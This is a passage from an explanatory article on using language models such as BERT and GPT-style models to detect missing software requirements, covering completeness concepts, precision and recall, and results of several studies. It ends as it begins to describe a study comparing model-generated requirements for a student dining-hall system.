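# Language models as detectors of incomplete requirements

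## What is an incomplete requirement, and how is a detector tested?

A software requirement is a statement of what a system must do, or of a condition it must meet. A requirements specification collects a system's requirements in one document. Programmers build from it, testers test against it, and in many projects it is the basis of the contract. Most specifications are written in ordinary sentences, and their writers forget things. Since about 2022, researchers have used language models, which are programs that learn from large collections of text to predict words, to try to find what the writers forgot.

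Forgotten requirements matter mostly because people find them late. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (Shefa, Salado and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that correcting a requirements error costs about 8 times as much in design as in the requirements phase, about 100 times as much during integration and testing, and over 1,500 times as much once the system is in operation. These estimates cover requirements errors of every kind, not just omissions, and they include a manufacturing stage, so they probably fit a satellite better than a phone app.

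Here is an invented specification for the booking system of a small clinic:

1. The system shall let a registered patient book any free appointment.
2. The system shall let a patient cancel an appointment up to 24 hours before it starts.
3. The system shall send a reminder to the patient's phone [to be determined] hours before the appointment.
4. The system shall show each doctor the day's appointments.
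5. The system shall charge the standard fee to a patient who misses an appointment.

Line 3 has an obvious gap, since the number of hours is missing. The subtle gap is that no line lets one person act for another. The clinic treats small children, and a four-year-old's parent has the phone and books the appointments. Nothing in the five lines suggests the second gap, so a reader has to know something about this clinic, or clinics in general, to notice it.

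### Two notions of completeness

The two gaps in the clinic's document correspond to a distinction that requirements researchers have used for decades. Zowghi and Gervasi (2003), in *On the Interplay Between Consistency, Completeness, and Correctness in Requirements Evolution*, start from three criteria that the software engineer Barry Boehm proposed for a complete document: it leaves nothing "to be determined", it defines everything it refers to, and it is missing no information. The first two make up internal completeness, which a reader can check using only the document. The blank in line 3 violates the first criterion, and the "standard fee" in line 5, which the document never defines, violates the second.

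Boehm's third mark is external completeness, which means that a specification lacks nothing an outside source indicates it should contain. The source may be a person, an older document or a model of the field. The clinic's receptionist would soon mention the children, while its accountant might never think of them but would ask about receipts for insurers. The specification is therefore incomplete in different ways depending on the source, and no final source settles the matter. Zowghi and Gervasi write that "the only truly complete specification of something would be the thing itself." Arora, Sabetzadeh and Briand (2019), in *An empirical study on the potential usefulness of domain models*, give two reasons why nobody can establish external completeness in absolute terms: an analyst can never be sure of having found all the relevant sources, or that those sources are themselves complete.

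They also put the point in logic, which shows exactly where the outside source comes in. Let *R* be the requirements, *D* a set of facts about the part of the world in which the system will work, and *S* the instructions for the machine. The machine's instructions are complete with respect to the requirements if

*S* ∪ *D* ⊨ *R*,

meaning that the instructions and the facts, taken together, logically guarantee the requirements. Suppose that *R* contains "every patient receives a reminder", that *S* sends reminders to patients' phones, and that *D* contains the fact that some patients are children without phones. The guarantee fails, and an analyst who has never seen a clinic could find the gap by working through the logic. Now suppose that the analyst has written in *D* that every patient has a phone. The proof goes through, and the gap is still there in the waiting room.

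The formula also provides no way to tell whether *R* is complete. Zowghi and Gervasi address this by treating requirements as a series of versions, starting with a statement of the customer's business needs. Each later version, together with its facts about the world, must guarantee what the previous one contained. In their worked example, a gate for an office building, the first statement is a single sentence: only authorized persons can enter. They openly assume that this statement is correct and leave it to the customer, or the analyst who first collected it, to show that it is.

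In practice, people settle for a specification that is complete enough for its purpose. Zowghi and Gervasi suggest that for a safety-critical system, this could mean a specification that covers the safety constraints and the requirements that follow from a hazard analysis. The 2011 edition of IEEE 29148, the international standard for requirements engineering, calls for a set containing "everything pertinent to the definition of the system", as quoted by Arora and colleagues, but the difficulty is then in deciding what is pertinent.

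### Checking before language models, and after

Checking external completeness requires a source to compare the requirements against. Before language models, analysts mostly used one of three. The first was a domain model, a diagram of the important concepts in a field and the relations between them. Arora and colleagues give an example from an aerospace simulator. If the writer of a requirement forgets that the simulation nodes must support FTP, a file-transfer protocol, the analyst can notice that FTP appears in the diagram but not in the text. The comparison would not reveal a forgotten web-service interface, because another requirement mentions a web service. The second source was interview transcripts or the documentation of older systems, from which tools extracted terms and looked for any that were absent from the new specification. The third was a fixed list, which analysts could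 use where a law or standard dictates the content. The tool in *AI-enabled Automation for Completeness Checking of Privacy Policies* (2021) checks policies against the GDPR, the European data-protection law, with 56 types of information and 23 criteria. It first labels the types that a policy contains and then applies if-then rules. For instance, a policy that relies on a person's consent must also mention the right to withdraw it.

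Each of these methods needs an artefact that may not exist. *A Preliminary Study on the Potential Usefulness of Open Domain Model* (2022) notes that many fields lack requirements-oriented domain models. Arora and colleagues explain that a company often has none for its own project either. Companies usually write the specification first because the contract depends on it, and they have little financial reason to build a domain model before the client has signed. Transcripts exist only if somebody recorded the interviews. The GDPR list took close work with lawyers from the firm Linklaters, and it does not help a clinic find out whether its booking system is missing something.

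A language model is attractive as the outside source because it is always available. Luitel, Hassani and Sabetzadeh (2023) argue in *Improving Requirements Completeness* that an analyst can use one without supplying any documents besides the specification, because the model has learned from millions of pages of text.

A masked language model learns by predicting a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. The best known is BERT, which Luitel and colleagues used. If the word "phone" is hidden in line 3 of the clinic's specification, the model returns a ranked list of words that would fit, some of which may point to matters the document never mentions. A generative model, such as GPT or Claude, writes text in answer to a prompt, so an analyst can paste in the specification and ask what is missing. Much of the field has since moved to generative models. *Generative AI for Requirements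 Engineering* (Cheng, Husen and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 105 studies from 2019 to 2024 and found that about two thirds used GPT models.

A model is still only one more source, and an incomplete one. In *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering*, Breaux and Singhal (2026) discuss tacit knowledge, which people who need the system have but never mention, because they do not realize they have it or cannot easily put it into words. Needs that nobody wrote down or said aloud are unlikely to be in a model's training text, so Breaux and Singhal conclude that its accuracy on them is likely to be poor. They base this on how training works and do not test it. If they are right, a model might well mention the children, since plenty of text about clinics mentions parents, and still miss that this clinic's second doctor works only on Thursdays.

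### Precision, recall and false alarms

A detector reads a specification and flags possible gaps. To test it, researchers compare its flags with a list of the actual gaps. Recall is the share of actual gaps that the detector flags. Precision is the share of its flags that point to an actual gap. The false-alarm rate is the share of places with nothing missing that the detector flags anyway.

Suppose a specification has 100 places where something could be missing, and 10 of them have a real gap. A detector flags 20 places, of which 5 have real gaps and 15 do not. Its recall is 5 out of 10, or 50%. Its precision is 5 out of 20, or 25%. Its false-alarm rate is 15 out of the 90 places without a gap, or about 17%.

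Those last two figures describe the same 15 mistakes, and they can drift very far apart. Take a longer document with 1,000 places, keep the detector exactly as it is, and change only how common the gaps are:

| Real gaps in 1,000 places | Gaps found | Wrong flags | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 250 | 83 | 50% | 75% |
| 100 | 50 | 150 | 50% | 25% |
| 20 | 10 | 163 | 50% | 5.8% |
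| 10 | 5 | 165 | 50% | 2.9% |

Recall stays at 50% throughout, because it depends only on what happens at the real gaps. Precision collapses, because the sound places multiply and a fixed fraction of them yields wrong flags. With *r* for recall, *f* for the false-alarm rate and *g* for the share of places that have a gap,

precision = *rg* / (*rg* + *f*(1 − *g*)).

In the bottom row, an analyst has to read 34 flags for each real gap found. Raising precision back to 25% without finding more gaps would require cutting the detector's false-alarm rate from 17% to about 1.5%.

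A precision figure therefore means little unless we know how common gaps were in the test. On 48 privacy policies that its developers had held out for testing, the GDPR tool found 300 of 334 violations and raised 23 wrong flags, for a recall of 89.8% and a precision of 92.9%. But gaps were common in those policies, which averaged about seven violations each across 23 criteria. If each criterion can fail at most once per policy, the tool's false-alarm rate was about 3%. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, its precision would be about 23% on carefully drafted policies in which one check in a hundred fails.

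That calculation is possible only because a fixed list of criteria defines the places where something could be missing. In an ordinary specification, nobody knows how many such places there are, so calculating a false-alarm rate requires first deciding what counts as a place. Precision and recall are easier to report for omissions because they can be calculated without the number of places.

Luitel and colleagues put recall ahead of precision, which they say is often necessary in requirements work. When they trained a filter to remove BERT's useless suggestions, they set it to treat discarding a useful suggestion as worse than keeping a useless one. This preference seems right if a person can dismiss a wrong flag in a few seconds, but it is less convincing at 34 flags per gap, when most people would stop reading. Wrong flags also do harm if somebody acts on them. Zowghi and Gervasi argue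 that each requirement an analyst adds for completeness may contradict an existing one.

### How researchers know what is missing

Measuring recall and precision requires a list of the real gaps, but no such list is ever final for external completeness. Researchers work around this problem in two ways.

One way to test a detector is to remove some content from a finished specification and check whether the detector notices. The main advantage of these seeded omissions is that the experimenters know exactly what they took out. The method also takes little effort. Luitel and colleagues had no expert opinion on what their 40 public specifications lacked, so they withheld part of each one. Together the specifications contained more than 23,000 sentences. *Detecting and Repairing Incomplete Software Requirements with Multi-LLM Ensembles* reports recall of 0 to 52% for single generative models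 on four specifications with seeded omissions.

Arora and colleagues took more care than most to make their omissions realistic. They drew 35 requirements from each of three industrial projects, and two researchers independently marked the phrases that a writer could plausibly forget. Experts from each project reviewed the choices. For example, they ruled out omitting the destination from a file-transfer requirement, since nobody would forget it. The researchers then removed more and more material at random and counted how many elements of the domain model no longer had a counterpart in the text. The count rose almost in a straight line, and more than four times as steeply when whole requirements were removed as when only details were. This shows that the domain model contained clues to the omissions but, as Arora and colleagues point out, not that an analyst looking at it would have spotted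 them.

A deeper limitation of seeding is that it can only remove requirements that some author thought of, and these may well be easier to recover than the ones authors really forget. In the clinic example, an experimenter could delete line 2, about cancelling, and check whether a detector flags the omission, but could not delete a line about parents because nobody wrote one. Seeding also distorts precision. If a detector answered "nothing here lets a parent book for a child", it would be right, but the experiment would count the flag as wrong because it doesn't match anything the experimenters removed.

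The other way to test a detector is to have experts list the defects in a specification and use their list as the answer key. Shefa and colleagues did this with quality criteria from INCOSE, a professional body for systems engineers, and compared ten models with the experts' judgements. Experts can notice that something is missing even if it was never in the document, so their judgement captures real omissions that seeding cannot. But expert review takes time, and the samples are small. One of the study's two sets has only 13 requirements, which the researchers picked at random from a larger NASA set, partly to keep the experts' task manageable.

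An expert key is also an outside source and can itself be incomplete. Experts overlook things and can disagree about whether a detail is missing or merely left to the designer. If a detector flags a real gap that the experts missed, the flag counts as an error unless somebody reviews it. Unlike most such studies, the one by Shefa and colleagues had evidence that its requirements were complete enough to build from, since independent developers had already built solutions from the NASA set and NASA experts had verified those solutions.

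## How does a masked language model suggest missing terms, and how accurate is it?

BERT fills in blanks in text but does not answer questions, so nobody can ask it what a specification lacks. *Using Language Models for Enhancing the Completeness of Natural-language Requirements* (Luitel, Hassani and Sabetzadeh, 2023) describes a program that uses BERT to look for missing terms. The program hides a specification's words one at a time and collects BERT's predictions for each blank, most of which are useless. In a later journal article, Luitel and colleagues tested the same method on specifications with smaller gaps and compared it with simpler word lists.

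### Words that fit the same blank

The researchers illustrate the idea with six requirements, R1 to R6, for a networked system. They show BERT the first three, with one word hidden in each, and ask for five predictions per blank. The wording here is shortened:

| Requirement shown to BERT | Hidden word | BERT's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| R1: reach a steady state quickly after reconfiguration, to maximize ___ | availability | performance, efficiency, stability, accuracy, reliability |
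| R2: keep operations logs for quality assurance and ___ purposes | audit | management, compliance, maintenance, safety, security |
| R3: warn if a ___ issue makes three or more users lose service at once | connectivity | network, service, traffic, technical, system |

BERT's input leaves out the other three requirements. R4 is about monitoring network traffic, R5 is about complying with privacy and security standards, and R6 calls for an emergency restart when the system detects stability issues. BERT's predictions for the blanks still include "network" and "traffic" in R3, "compliance" and "security" in R2, and "stability" in R1. An analyst who had forgotten R4 to R6 would have five words as hints to what was missing.

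This works because words that fit the same blank tend to belong to the same subject. "Audit" and "compliance" both fit a sentence about the purpose of logs, and a system that needs logs for audit often needs them for compliance too. BERT has learned only which words people use in sentences like R2, and has no information about R5 or its absence.

### The six steps

The full method hides many more words than the example does, and most of its steps deal with the resulting flood of predictions.

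1. A parser splits the specification into sentences and words. It labels each word as a noun, verb and so on, and reduces it to its dictionary form, or lemma, so that "running" and "ran" both become "run".
2. The program goes through the sentences and hides one noun or verb at a time, since nouns and verbs carry most of a requirement's meaning. For each blank, BERT returns 15 words with a probability for each.
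3. The program drops every prediction whose lemma already appears in the specification. It also drops the 250 most common English words and anything on published lists of vague words and stopwords, such as "any" and "other".
4. A tool called WikiDoMiner takes key phrases from the specification and collects the Wikipedia articles that match them directly. For an aerospace specification, these might include articles on aircraft and fluid dynamics.
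5. The program describes each remaining prediction by 13 properties, some of which depend on the Wikipedia articles.
6. A classifier, trained beforehand on other specifications, uses the 13 properties to keep or discard each prediction.

What comes out is a list of words, and the analyst can trace each one back to the sentence that produced it.

R1 contains six nouns and verbs, not counting "shall", so BERT makes 90 predictions for that sentence. A specification of several hundred sentences produces tens of thousands of predictions before pruning.

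BERT also processes one sentence at a time, never the whole specification. It proposes words that may be missing, and step 3 checks whether each one is absent by looking it up in the document's vocabulary.

### How the researchers scored it

The 40 specifications in which the researchers seeded omissions come from PURE, a public collection of 79 requirements documents. The researchers cleaned them by removing tables of contents, headers and similar material. The 40 cover 15 fields, and their subjects include a childcare centre and a NASA crew return vehicle. The specification for an instant messenger has 74 sentences, while the one for a database for moving telephone numbers between carriers has 3,754.

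The researchers used 20 documents to tune the method and train the classifier, and kept the other 20 for testing. They started the test set with one randomly chosen document from each field so that it would be varied.

For each test document, the program withheld randomly chosen sentences, half of them in one condition and a tenth in the other, and ran on the rest as if they were the whole specification. The researchers repeated this with five random splits per document to reduce the effect of chance. With three filter settings and two conditions, that made 600 runs.

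To score a run, let *X* be the set of lemmas in the sentences that BERT saw, *Y* the set of lemmas in the withheld sentences, and *C* the common words and stopwords. The words worth finding are

*N* = (*Y* − *X*) − *C*,

that is, the words that occur only in the withheld part and are not trivial. Let *D* be the set of predictions that survive, with repeats removed. The two scores are

Accuracy = (number of words in *D* that match some word in *N*) / (number of words in *D*),

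Coverage = (number of words in *N* that match some word in *D*) / (number of words in *N*).

Accuracy is analogous to precision, and Coverage to recall. The researchers chose new names because their matching is inexact, so several predictions can match the same missing word. All of those predictions count towards Accuracy, but the missing word counts only once towards Coverage. The name "Accuracy" is unfortunate because in machine learning it normally means the share of all decisions that a classifier gets right, and the article also uses it that way.

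Two words match if their meanings are close enough according to GloVe, a model that represents each word as a list of 50 numbers based on which words occur near it in large collections of text. The program computes the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 when they point the same way, and accepts a match at 0.85 or above. Requiring an exact match would be too strict, since a prediction of "encryption" could well remind an analyst of a missing security requirement.

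In the example, BERT makes 15 predictions, of which "service" and "system" are excluded because they already appear in R1 to R3. Five of the remaining 13 match something in the withheld requirements, R4 to R6, for an Accuracy of 38%. Those requirements contain about 15 content words that R1 to R3 lack, so the five matches give a Coverage of about 33%. The five matches include "compliance" for "comply".

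### Results on unseen specifications

Real documents gave similar Coverage but far lower Accuracy. With half of each test document withheld and no filter, BERT's predictions pointed to 40.04% of the missing words, and 12.11% of the predictions were useful. With a tenth withheld, Coverage was 39.25% and Accuracy was 2.25%.

The table shows results with and without the classifier from step 6. The researchers trained lenient, moderate and strict versions of that classifier. The last column is 1 divided by Accuracy, which is how many suggested words an analyst has to read for each useful one.

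| Withheld | Filter | Accuracy | Coverage | Words read per useful word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | none | 12.11% | 40.04% | 8 |
| Half | lenient | about 25% | about 35% | 4 |
| Half | moderate | about 33% | about 28% | 3 |
| Half | strict | about 48% | about 20% | 2 |
| A tenth | none | 2.25% | 39.25% | 44 |
| A tenth | lenient | 4.41% | about 33% | 23 |
| A tenth | moderate | about 5.6% | about 27% | 18 |
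| A tenth | strict | about 8.3% | about 18% | 12 |

The two lowest Accuracy figures are rougher than the rest because Luitel and colleagues give only their average gains over the unfiltered score. At least one of these gains is also inconsistent with the other figures. They put the lenient filter's gain at 1.76 points, but 4.41% is 2.16 points above 2.25%.

Withholding a tenth of a specification is closer to what an analyst would face than withholding half, and in that condition the unfiltered list contains 43 useless words for every useful one. The researchers attribute the drop in Accuracy to the amount of text. When only a tenth is missing, BERT has 1.8 times as many sentences to make predictions from, while the withheld part is a fifth of the size. If the numbers of suggestions and hits scaled exactly with these amounts, Accuracy would fall by a factor of nine. It fell by a factor of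 5.4, probably because longer documents repeat their vocabulary and the score counts each suggested word once. The drop occurs mainly because gaps are rarer, which sharply lowers any detector's precision, and the longer text adds some false alarms.

*A Language-model-based Approach for Detecting Incompleteness in Natural-language Requirements* (Luitel, 2023), a master's thesis on the same project, adds a data point between the two. With a fifth withheld and no filter, Coverage was about the same as with half withheld, but Accuracy was a third as high. That would put Accuracy at around 4%, or one useful word in every 25 read.

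None of the experiments withheld less than a tenth of the sentences, and a specification that its authors consider finished may well lack less than that. The conference paper predicted that at some point the withheld part would become too small for relevant predictions, and left finding that point to further research. The Coverage results show no sign of it so far. But if Coverage stayed near 40% with only a hundredth of the sentences missing, Accuracy would probably be well under 1%, and the analyst would have to read hundreds of words to find a relevant one.

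Reading 44 words per hit is much less work than reading 44 claims that a requirement is missing, because an analyst can dismiss most single words at a glance. But some words will look plausible, and the analyst then has to go back to the sentence that produced each one and decide whether it points to a missing requirement. Nobody has measured how long these checks take.

### Choosing 15 predictions

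Using 15 predictions per blank also trades some Accuracy for Coverage. Luitel and colleagues compared 5, 10, 15 and 20 predictions on the training documents. Going from 10 to 15 raised Coverage by 3.2 points on average and lowered Accuracy from 14.12% to 11.97%. Only the loss in Accuracy was statistically significant, so the choice of 15 rests on their view that Coverage matters more. An analyst who wants to review fewer suggestions could reasonably pick 10.

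At 20 predictions, Coverage stopped rising and fell slightly, which should be impossible because the 20 predictions include the first 15. Luitel explains that each setting ran on a different random split of the documents. Small differences between settings, including the 3.2 points, may therefore be due only to the split.

### What the filter learns

To train the classifier, the researchers withheld half of each of the 20 training documents and labelled 61,996 predictions as relevant or not, depending on whether they matched a withheld word. That is about 3,100 predictions per half-document even after step 3, though the count may include repeats.

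The 13 properties are general so that a classifier trained on one field will work in another. They include the length of the predicted word, whether it is the same part of speech as the hidden word, how close the two are in spelling and meaning, and how common the predicted word is in the Wikipedia articles. The researchers measured how much each property helps to tell relevant predictions from irrelevant ones. The most informative property was how often BERT predicted the same word across the whole document. A word predicted for several different blanks is apparently more likely to be relevant than one that fits a single blank well.

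BERT's own probability for the word was nearly useless, coming second to last in Luitel's ranking. The probability measures how well a word fits its sentence, not whether the document needs it elsewhere, and a word that fits perfectly is often a synonym of the masked word.

The three versions of the filter differ in how they treat mistakes. Irrelevant predictions outnumber relevant ones in the training data, and a classifier trained on such data tends to discard too many relevant predictions. The strict filter is a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote, trained on all the data. The moderate filter is also a random forest, but it is trained on a balanced set, with enough irrelevant predictions removed to make the two kinds equally common. The lenient filter is a support vector machine, which looks for a boundary between the two kinds. It is trained on the balanced set and penalizes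 discarding a relevant prediction twice as heavily as keeping an irrelevant one.

The filters looked much better in training than on the test documents, and the training results show why. The researchers used cross-validation, which trains a classifier on nine tenths of the labelled data and scores it on the rest, ten times over. The lenient filter kept 92.4% of the relevant predictions, and 70% of what it kept was relevant. On a balanced set, this means it kept about 92 of every 100 relevant predictions and about 40 of every 100 irrelevant ones.

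When half of a test document's sentences are withheld, only 12 in 100 of BERT's predictions are relevant. At the rates measured on its training documents, the filter would keep 11 of those 12 and about 35 of the 88 others, so 24% of the remaining list would be relevant. The measured figure was about 25%. When a tenth of the sentences are withheld, 2.25 in 100 predictions are relevant, and the same calculation gives about 5%, compared with a measured 4.41%. The filter therefore seems to work about as well on new documents as on the ones it was trained on, but it has far more irrelevant predictions to remove.

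A filter can only remove words, so it can also remove useful suggestions. The strict filter halves Coverage, from about 40% to about 20%. At the lenient setting, the loss of Coverage was not statistically significant with half withheld. It was significant with a tenth withheld, although the filter still cut the amount of reading roughly in half. Luitel's thesis reports that filtering badly reduced Coverage with a fifth withheld, which is hard to reconcile with the modest losses that the journal article reports for a tenth.

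### The 82% that isn't there

Readers of one survey may get a very different impression of the method. In *From LLMs to LLM-based Agents for Software Engineering*, Jin, Huang and colleagues (2024) write that BERT "achieved a precision of 82%", which they take to mean that 82% of the missing terms it predicted were correct. They are clearly describing this work, since they mention the 40 PURE specifications with over 23,000 sentences.

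Neither the conference paper nor the journal article reports such a figure for BERT's predictions. The closest candidates are two cross-validation scores that round to 82%, in a table comparing possible filters that is the same in both versions. A decision tree trained on the full data classified 82.3% of the predictions correctly, and a support vector machine trained on the balanced data had a recall of 81.7%. Neither score is a precision, and the highest precision in the table is 79.1%. The finished method uses neither classifier. Jin and colleagues may have taken one of these scores and mislabelled it, but the origin of the 82% is unconfirmed.

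Even if that is the explanation, the number measures how well a classifier sorts predictions BERT has already made, in a set where relevant predictions are much more common than they would be in practice. Accuracy, the figure that matches the survey's description, was 12.11% with half of the document withheld and 2.25% with a tenth withheld. The strict filter raises the first figure to about 48% but misses four fifths of the withheld words.

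The experiments measured only whether words on a list matched words in withheld sentences. No specification became more complete, although the survey also credits BERT with filling in the missing parts and "significantly improving the completeness of requirements".

### Would a simpler list do as well?

BERT is small by current standards, with about 110 million parameters in the version used here, but it is still harder to use than a word list. Luitel and colleagues therefore compared its unfiltered predictions with three lists that need no language model. The first contained common English words, from the 250th most common to the 2,000th. (Their pseudocode stops at the 1,000th.) The second contained the words most characteristic of the Wikipedia articles from step 4. The third contained synonyms, from the lexical database WordNet, of the words in the sentences given to BERT. In the journal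 article, BERT beat all three lists on both scores, although its lead in Accuracy over the Wikipedia list was only borderline significant.

The results in Luitel's thesis differ slightly from those in the journal article. In the thesis, the common words and the Wikipedia words had slightly higher Accuracy than BERT, though the differences were not statistically significant, and only the synonyms did clearly worse. The thesis used common words up to the 1,000th, so a longer list in the journal article may explain part of the difference. BERT's Coverage was far higher in both versions.

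I would put less weight on BERT's lead in Coverage than its size suggests. In the thesis, BERT's Coverage is more than 5,000% above the Wikipedia list's, so the list covered less than 1% of the missing words. A list that covers so little must be very short or very badly chosen. The researchers acknowledge that they could have raised the Coverage of the common words and the Wikipedia words by making the lists longer, but this would have lowered Accuracy. A fairer test would give every method the same number of suggestions and count the hits. The existing comparison shows only that BERT finds many more missing words than these particular lists, with similar or better Accuracy.

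BERT also has an advantage that neither score measures. Each suggestion comes from a particular sentence, so an analyst who wonders why "traffic" is on the list can look at R3. The synonyms can also be traced to a sentence, but the common words are the same for every specification, and the Wikipedia words have no obvious link to any one requirement. Luitel and colleagues doubt that engineers would read through a list with no explanation.

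### Do the matches mean anything?

All of these scores depend on which words a program counts as matches. About 76% of the matches were exact. To check the other 24%, the researchers asked two computer science doctoral students, neither an author and both with over four years of industry experience, to judge 40 randomly chosen pairs. Each student saw a sentence from the withheld text and decided whether BERT's word was a useful match for a word in it. A synonym counted as useful, and so did a word that would prompt further thought, such as "car" for "vehicle".

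One student accepted 30 of the 40 pairs and the other accepted 35. Four pairs were rejected by both. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which the researchers call moderate. From these judgements, the researchers estimate that between 2.4% and 6% of all matches are bad. The upper figure rises to 6.6% if a match must convince both students, because 11 pairs were rejected by one or both of them.

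So the 0.85 threshold probably doesn't inflate the results by much. But the students could see the withheld sentence when they judged whether a suggested word was related to it, while an analyst has only the word and has to come up with the sentence. The researchers also assumed that exact matches needed no checking, but an exact match shows only that the words are the same. If BERT suggests "application" and a withheld sentence mentions an application form, the program counts a hit even if BERT's sentence was about something else.

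### Words are not requirements

The method produces words, which the analyst has to turn into requirements. Suppose BERT suggests "child" for a blank in the clinic's specification. An analyst might realize that parents need to book for their children, think of a children's discount, or delete the word. Coverage counts the suggestion as a success in all three cases if a withheld sentence contained the word.

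The method also cannot find a missing requirement whose content words all appear elsewhere in the specification. For example, the clinic's specification lets patients cancel appointments but lacks the requirement "The system shall let a doctor cancel an appointment." Every content word in that sentence already occurs in the other five lines, so step 3 would discard each of them. Missing such a requirement does not lower the score either, because *N* contains only new words. A Coverage of 40% therefore means that the detector found 40% of the new words. An analyst might recover more or less than 40% of the missing requirements, since one word may be enough to recall a requirement and five may not be.

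### Random deletion is a kind test

A further problem with random deletion is that it almost never removes a whole topic, which is often what people forget. If a specification has five sentences on a topic and the program withholds half of all sentences, the chance that all five disappear is about 1 in 32. If it withholds a tenth, the chance is about 1 in 100,000. Some sentences on the topic nearly always remain, and BERT's predictions for those sentences are a good source of related words.

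The clinic's requirements do not mention children, so BERT would have to suggest terms about them from sentences about registered patients and reminders. This is probably harder than suggesting them from other sentences about children, though we cannot tell from the experiments how much harder. The 40% figure probably overstates how much the method would find when authors overlook an entire subject, and is probably a better guide to omissions within subjects they covered.

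Many PURE documents also mix requirements with background text, which the researchers left in because they often couldn't tell the two apart without expert help. Some of the "omissions" were therefore words from introductions and explanations, where a gap matters less than in a requirement. Results were slightly better than average for documents in which the distinction was clear and requirements made up most of the text.

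Luitel and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They did not build a tool for analysts or study whether analysts who see the list write better specifications, though they call such studies "a must". They used only the original BERT because they lacked computing power, and ChatGPT came out while they were working. They thought ChatGPT would probably be a better source of knowledge about what a specification lacks.

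## How are generative models used to look for missing requirements?

A generative model can write a missing requirement in full, such as the one absent from the clinic's specification that would let a doctor cancel an appointment. BERT could not reveal that gap because it predicts only single words, which leaves the reader to guess what requirement a word like "child" suggests.

Complete requirements are harder to score than single words. A program can check whether "audit" matches a withheld word, but a person has to judge whether "a guardian may manage a minor's bookings" means the same as "a parent can book for a child". A person also has to decide whether a suggestion that matches nothing is a mistake or a gap that the experimenters had missed.

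The simplest design is a single prompt. *A systematic review of generative AI usage for IT project management* (2026) describes an experiment in which Mahbub and colleagues asked GPT-4, without examples, to find ambiguous, inconsistent and incomplete requirements. GPT-4 did best on incompleteness, with a precision of 0.61, so about four in ten of its incompleteness flags were wrong. Most other designs give the model something definite to compare the specification with.

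### Questions with no answer

Ezzini, Abualhaija and colleagues (2023), in *AI-based Question Answering Assistance for Analyzing Natural-language Requirements*, built an early tool called QAssist, which searches for answers to an analyst's questions. In one example, an aerospace specification mentions a spacecraft's "wet mass", and a developer asks what the term means. The answer is in a Wikipedia article but not in the specification, so the analyst learns that a definition is missing. For another question, QAssist points to a requirement to compute the wet mass without specifying exactly how often, which is a second gap.

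QAssist takes a question and a specification and works in four steps:

1. It picks the document most relevant to the question from a collection about the field. If no collection exists, it builds one from Wikipedia, using phrases from the specification.
2. It splits both the specification and that document into passages of at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), because models like BERT cannot read more at once.
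3. It ranks the passages by relevance and keeps the best few from each source.
4. A language model marks the words in each passage that most likely answer the question.

Ezzini and colleagues tested QAssist on 387 question-answer pairs about six specifications from three fields. QAssist ranked the right passage among the top three 90.1% of the time in the specification and 96.5% of the time in the background document. It marked the correct answer with 84.2% accuracy.

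These scores measure how well QAssist finds answers that exist, but an analyst looking for gaps needs to know when there is no answer. QAssist returns its best passages either way, so the analyst has to judge whether any of them answers the question. About one answer in ten lies outside the top three passages, so some apparent gaps will be answers that the search missed. The analyst also has to think of the question, such as whether a parent can book for a child, and by then has already found the gap.

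Generative models can supply the questions. Singh, Suman and Patidar (2026), in *HiddenLens*, look for hidden assumptions, which they define for a requirement *R* as

*A*(*R*) = *W*(*R*) \ *E*(*R*),

where *W*(*R*) is everything a competent software architect would have to assume in order to build *R* correctly, and *E*(*R*) is the part that *R* states. Their program first uses BERT to pick out the words that leave the most unresolved, such as "quickly". A generative model then spells out the assumption behind each one and what could fail if it is wrong. A classifier sorts the assumptions into six categories, such as performance and security, and the generative model offers the analyst possible answers. Once the analyst has confirmed or edited one, the program rewrites the requirement.

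On 312 requirements containing 847 marked assumptions, HiddenLens had a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.78. The requirements averaged nearly three assumptions each, so precision would probably be lower on a carefully written specification with fewer assumptions. HiddenLens also processes one requirement at a time. It could flag that the clinic's reminder requirement doesn't state how many hours before an appointment the reminder is sent, but it would miss the omission of parents because no line mentions them.

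### Comparing the text with a diagram

Arora and colleagues showed that a domain model can help reveal missing requirements, but few companies have one. A generative model can extract a domain model from the specification, compare it with the requirements, and write a requirement for each element they don't cover.

However, a diagram drawn from a specification contains only what the specification contains, unless the language model adds something from its training. A diagram of the clinic's five-line specification would show patients, doctors, appointments, reminders and fees. The comparison would reveal the missing parents only if the model added a guardian.

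Researchers who study generated diagrams usually count such additions as errors. *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation* (2026) examines class diagrams, which show the kinds of things a system deals with and how they relate. It classes a date of birth and a gender as fabricated because the description never mentioned them. For the clinic, though, a date of birth would be a useful suggestion, since the system needs one to recognize a child. The study also found a model omitting things the text did mention. In one description, tables consist of rows and columns, but the model's reasoning included tables, rows and cells and left out columns. A checker working from that diagram would have no reason to look for missing requirements about columns.

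Models may also add too little to the class diagrams they generate. According to *UML Class Diagram Evaluation and Repair Strategies based on LLMs* (2026), they take classes mostly from explicit cues in the text, while human experts infer unstated business rules and add parts the system will need. If that holds generally, a generated diagram is a weaker outside source for finding missing requirements than the expert-built ones that Arora and colleagues tested.

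A more systematic comparison needs less imagination from the model. *Unlocking the Silent Needs* describes ReqCompleter, which lists the things a system handles and checks whether the requirements let somebody create, read, update and delete each one. Part of such a table for the clinic would look like this:

| | Create | Read | Update | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | line 1 | line 4 | none | line 2 |
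| Patient's registration | none | none | none | none |
| Fee for a missed appointment | line 5 | none | none | none |

Two of the blanks are real gaps. Patients can book and cancel an appointment but not move it, and line 1 refers to registered patients, but no line lets anyone register. Other blanks may be deliberate. For example, the clinic might not want anyone to delete a fee.

ReqCompleter uses a language model to fill in the blanks with requirements, and a diagram of the system's entities to keep the model on topic. In seven cases from fields such as e-commerce and logistics, it improved completeness by 20% to 88% over general-purpose models and reduced invented content by 2.4% to 13.9%. But restricting the model to the diagram would probably also exclude the guardian, who has no row in the table.

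### Writing a second list

A model can also write its own requirements from a short project description, for the analyst to compare with the existing ones. To test how much such a list would contain, Gupta, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-assisted web application functional requirements generation*, gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 a problem statement for a system that runs two student dining halls at their institute. They compared the results with the institute's existing specification.

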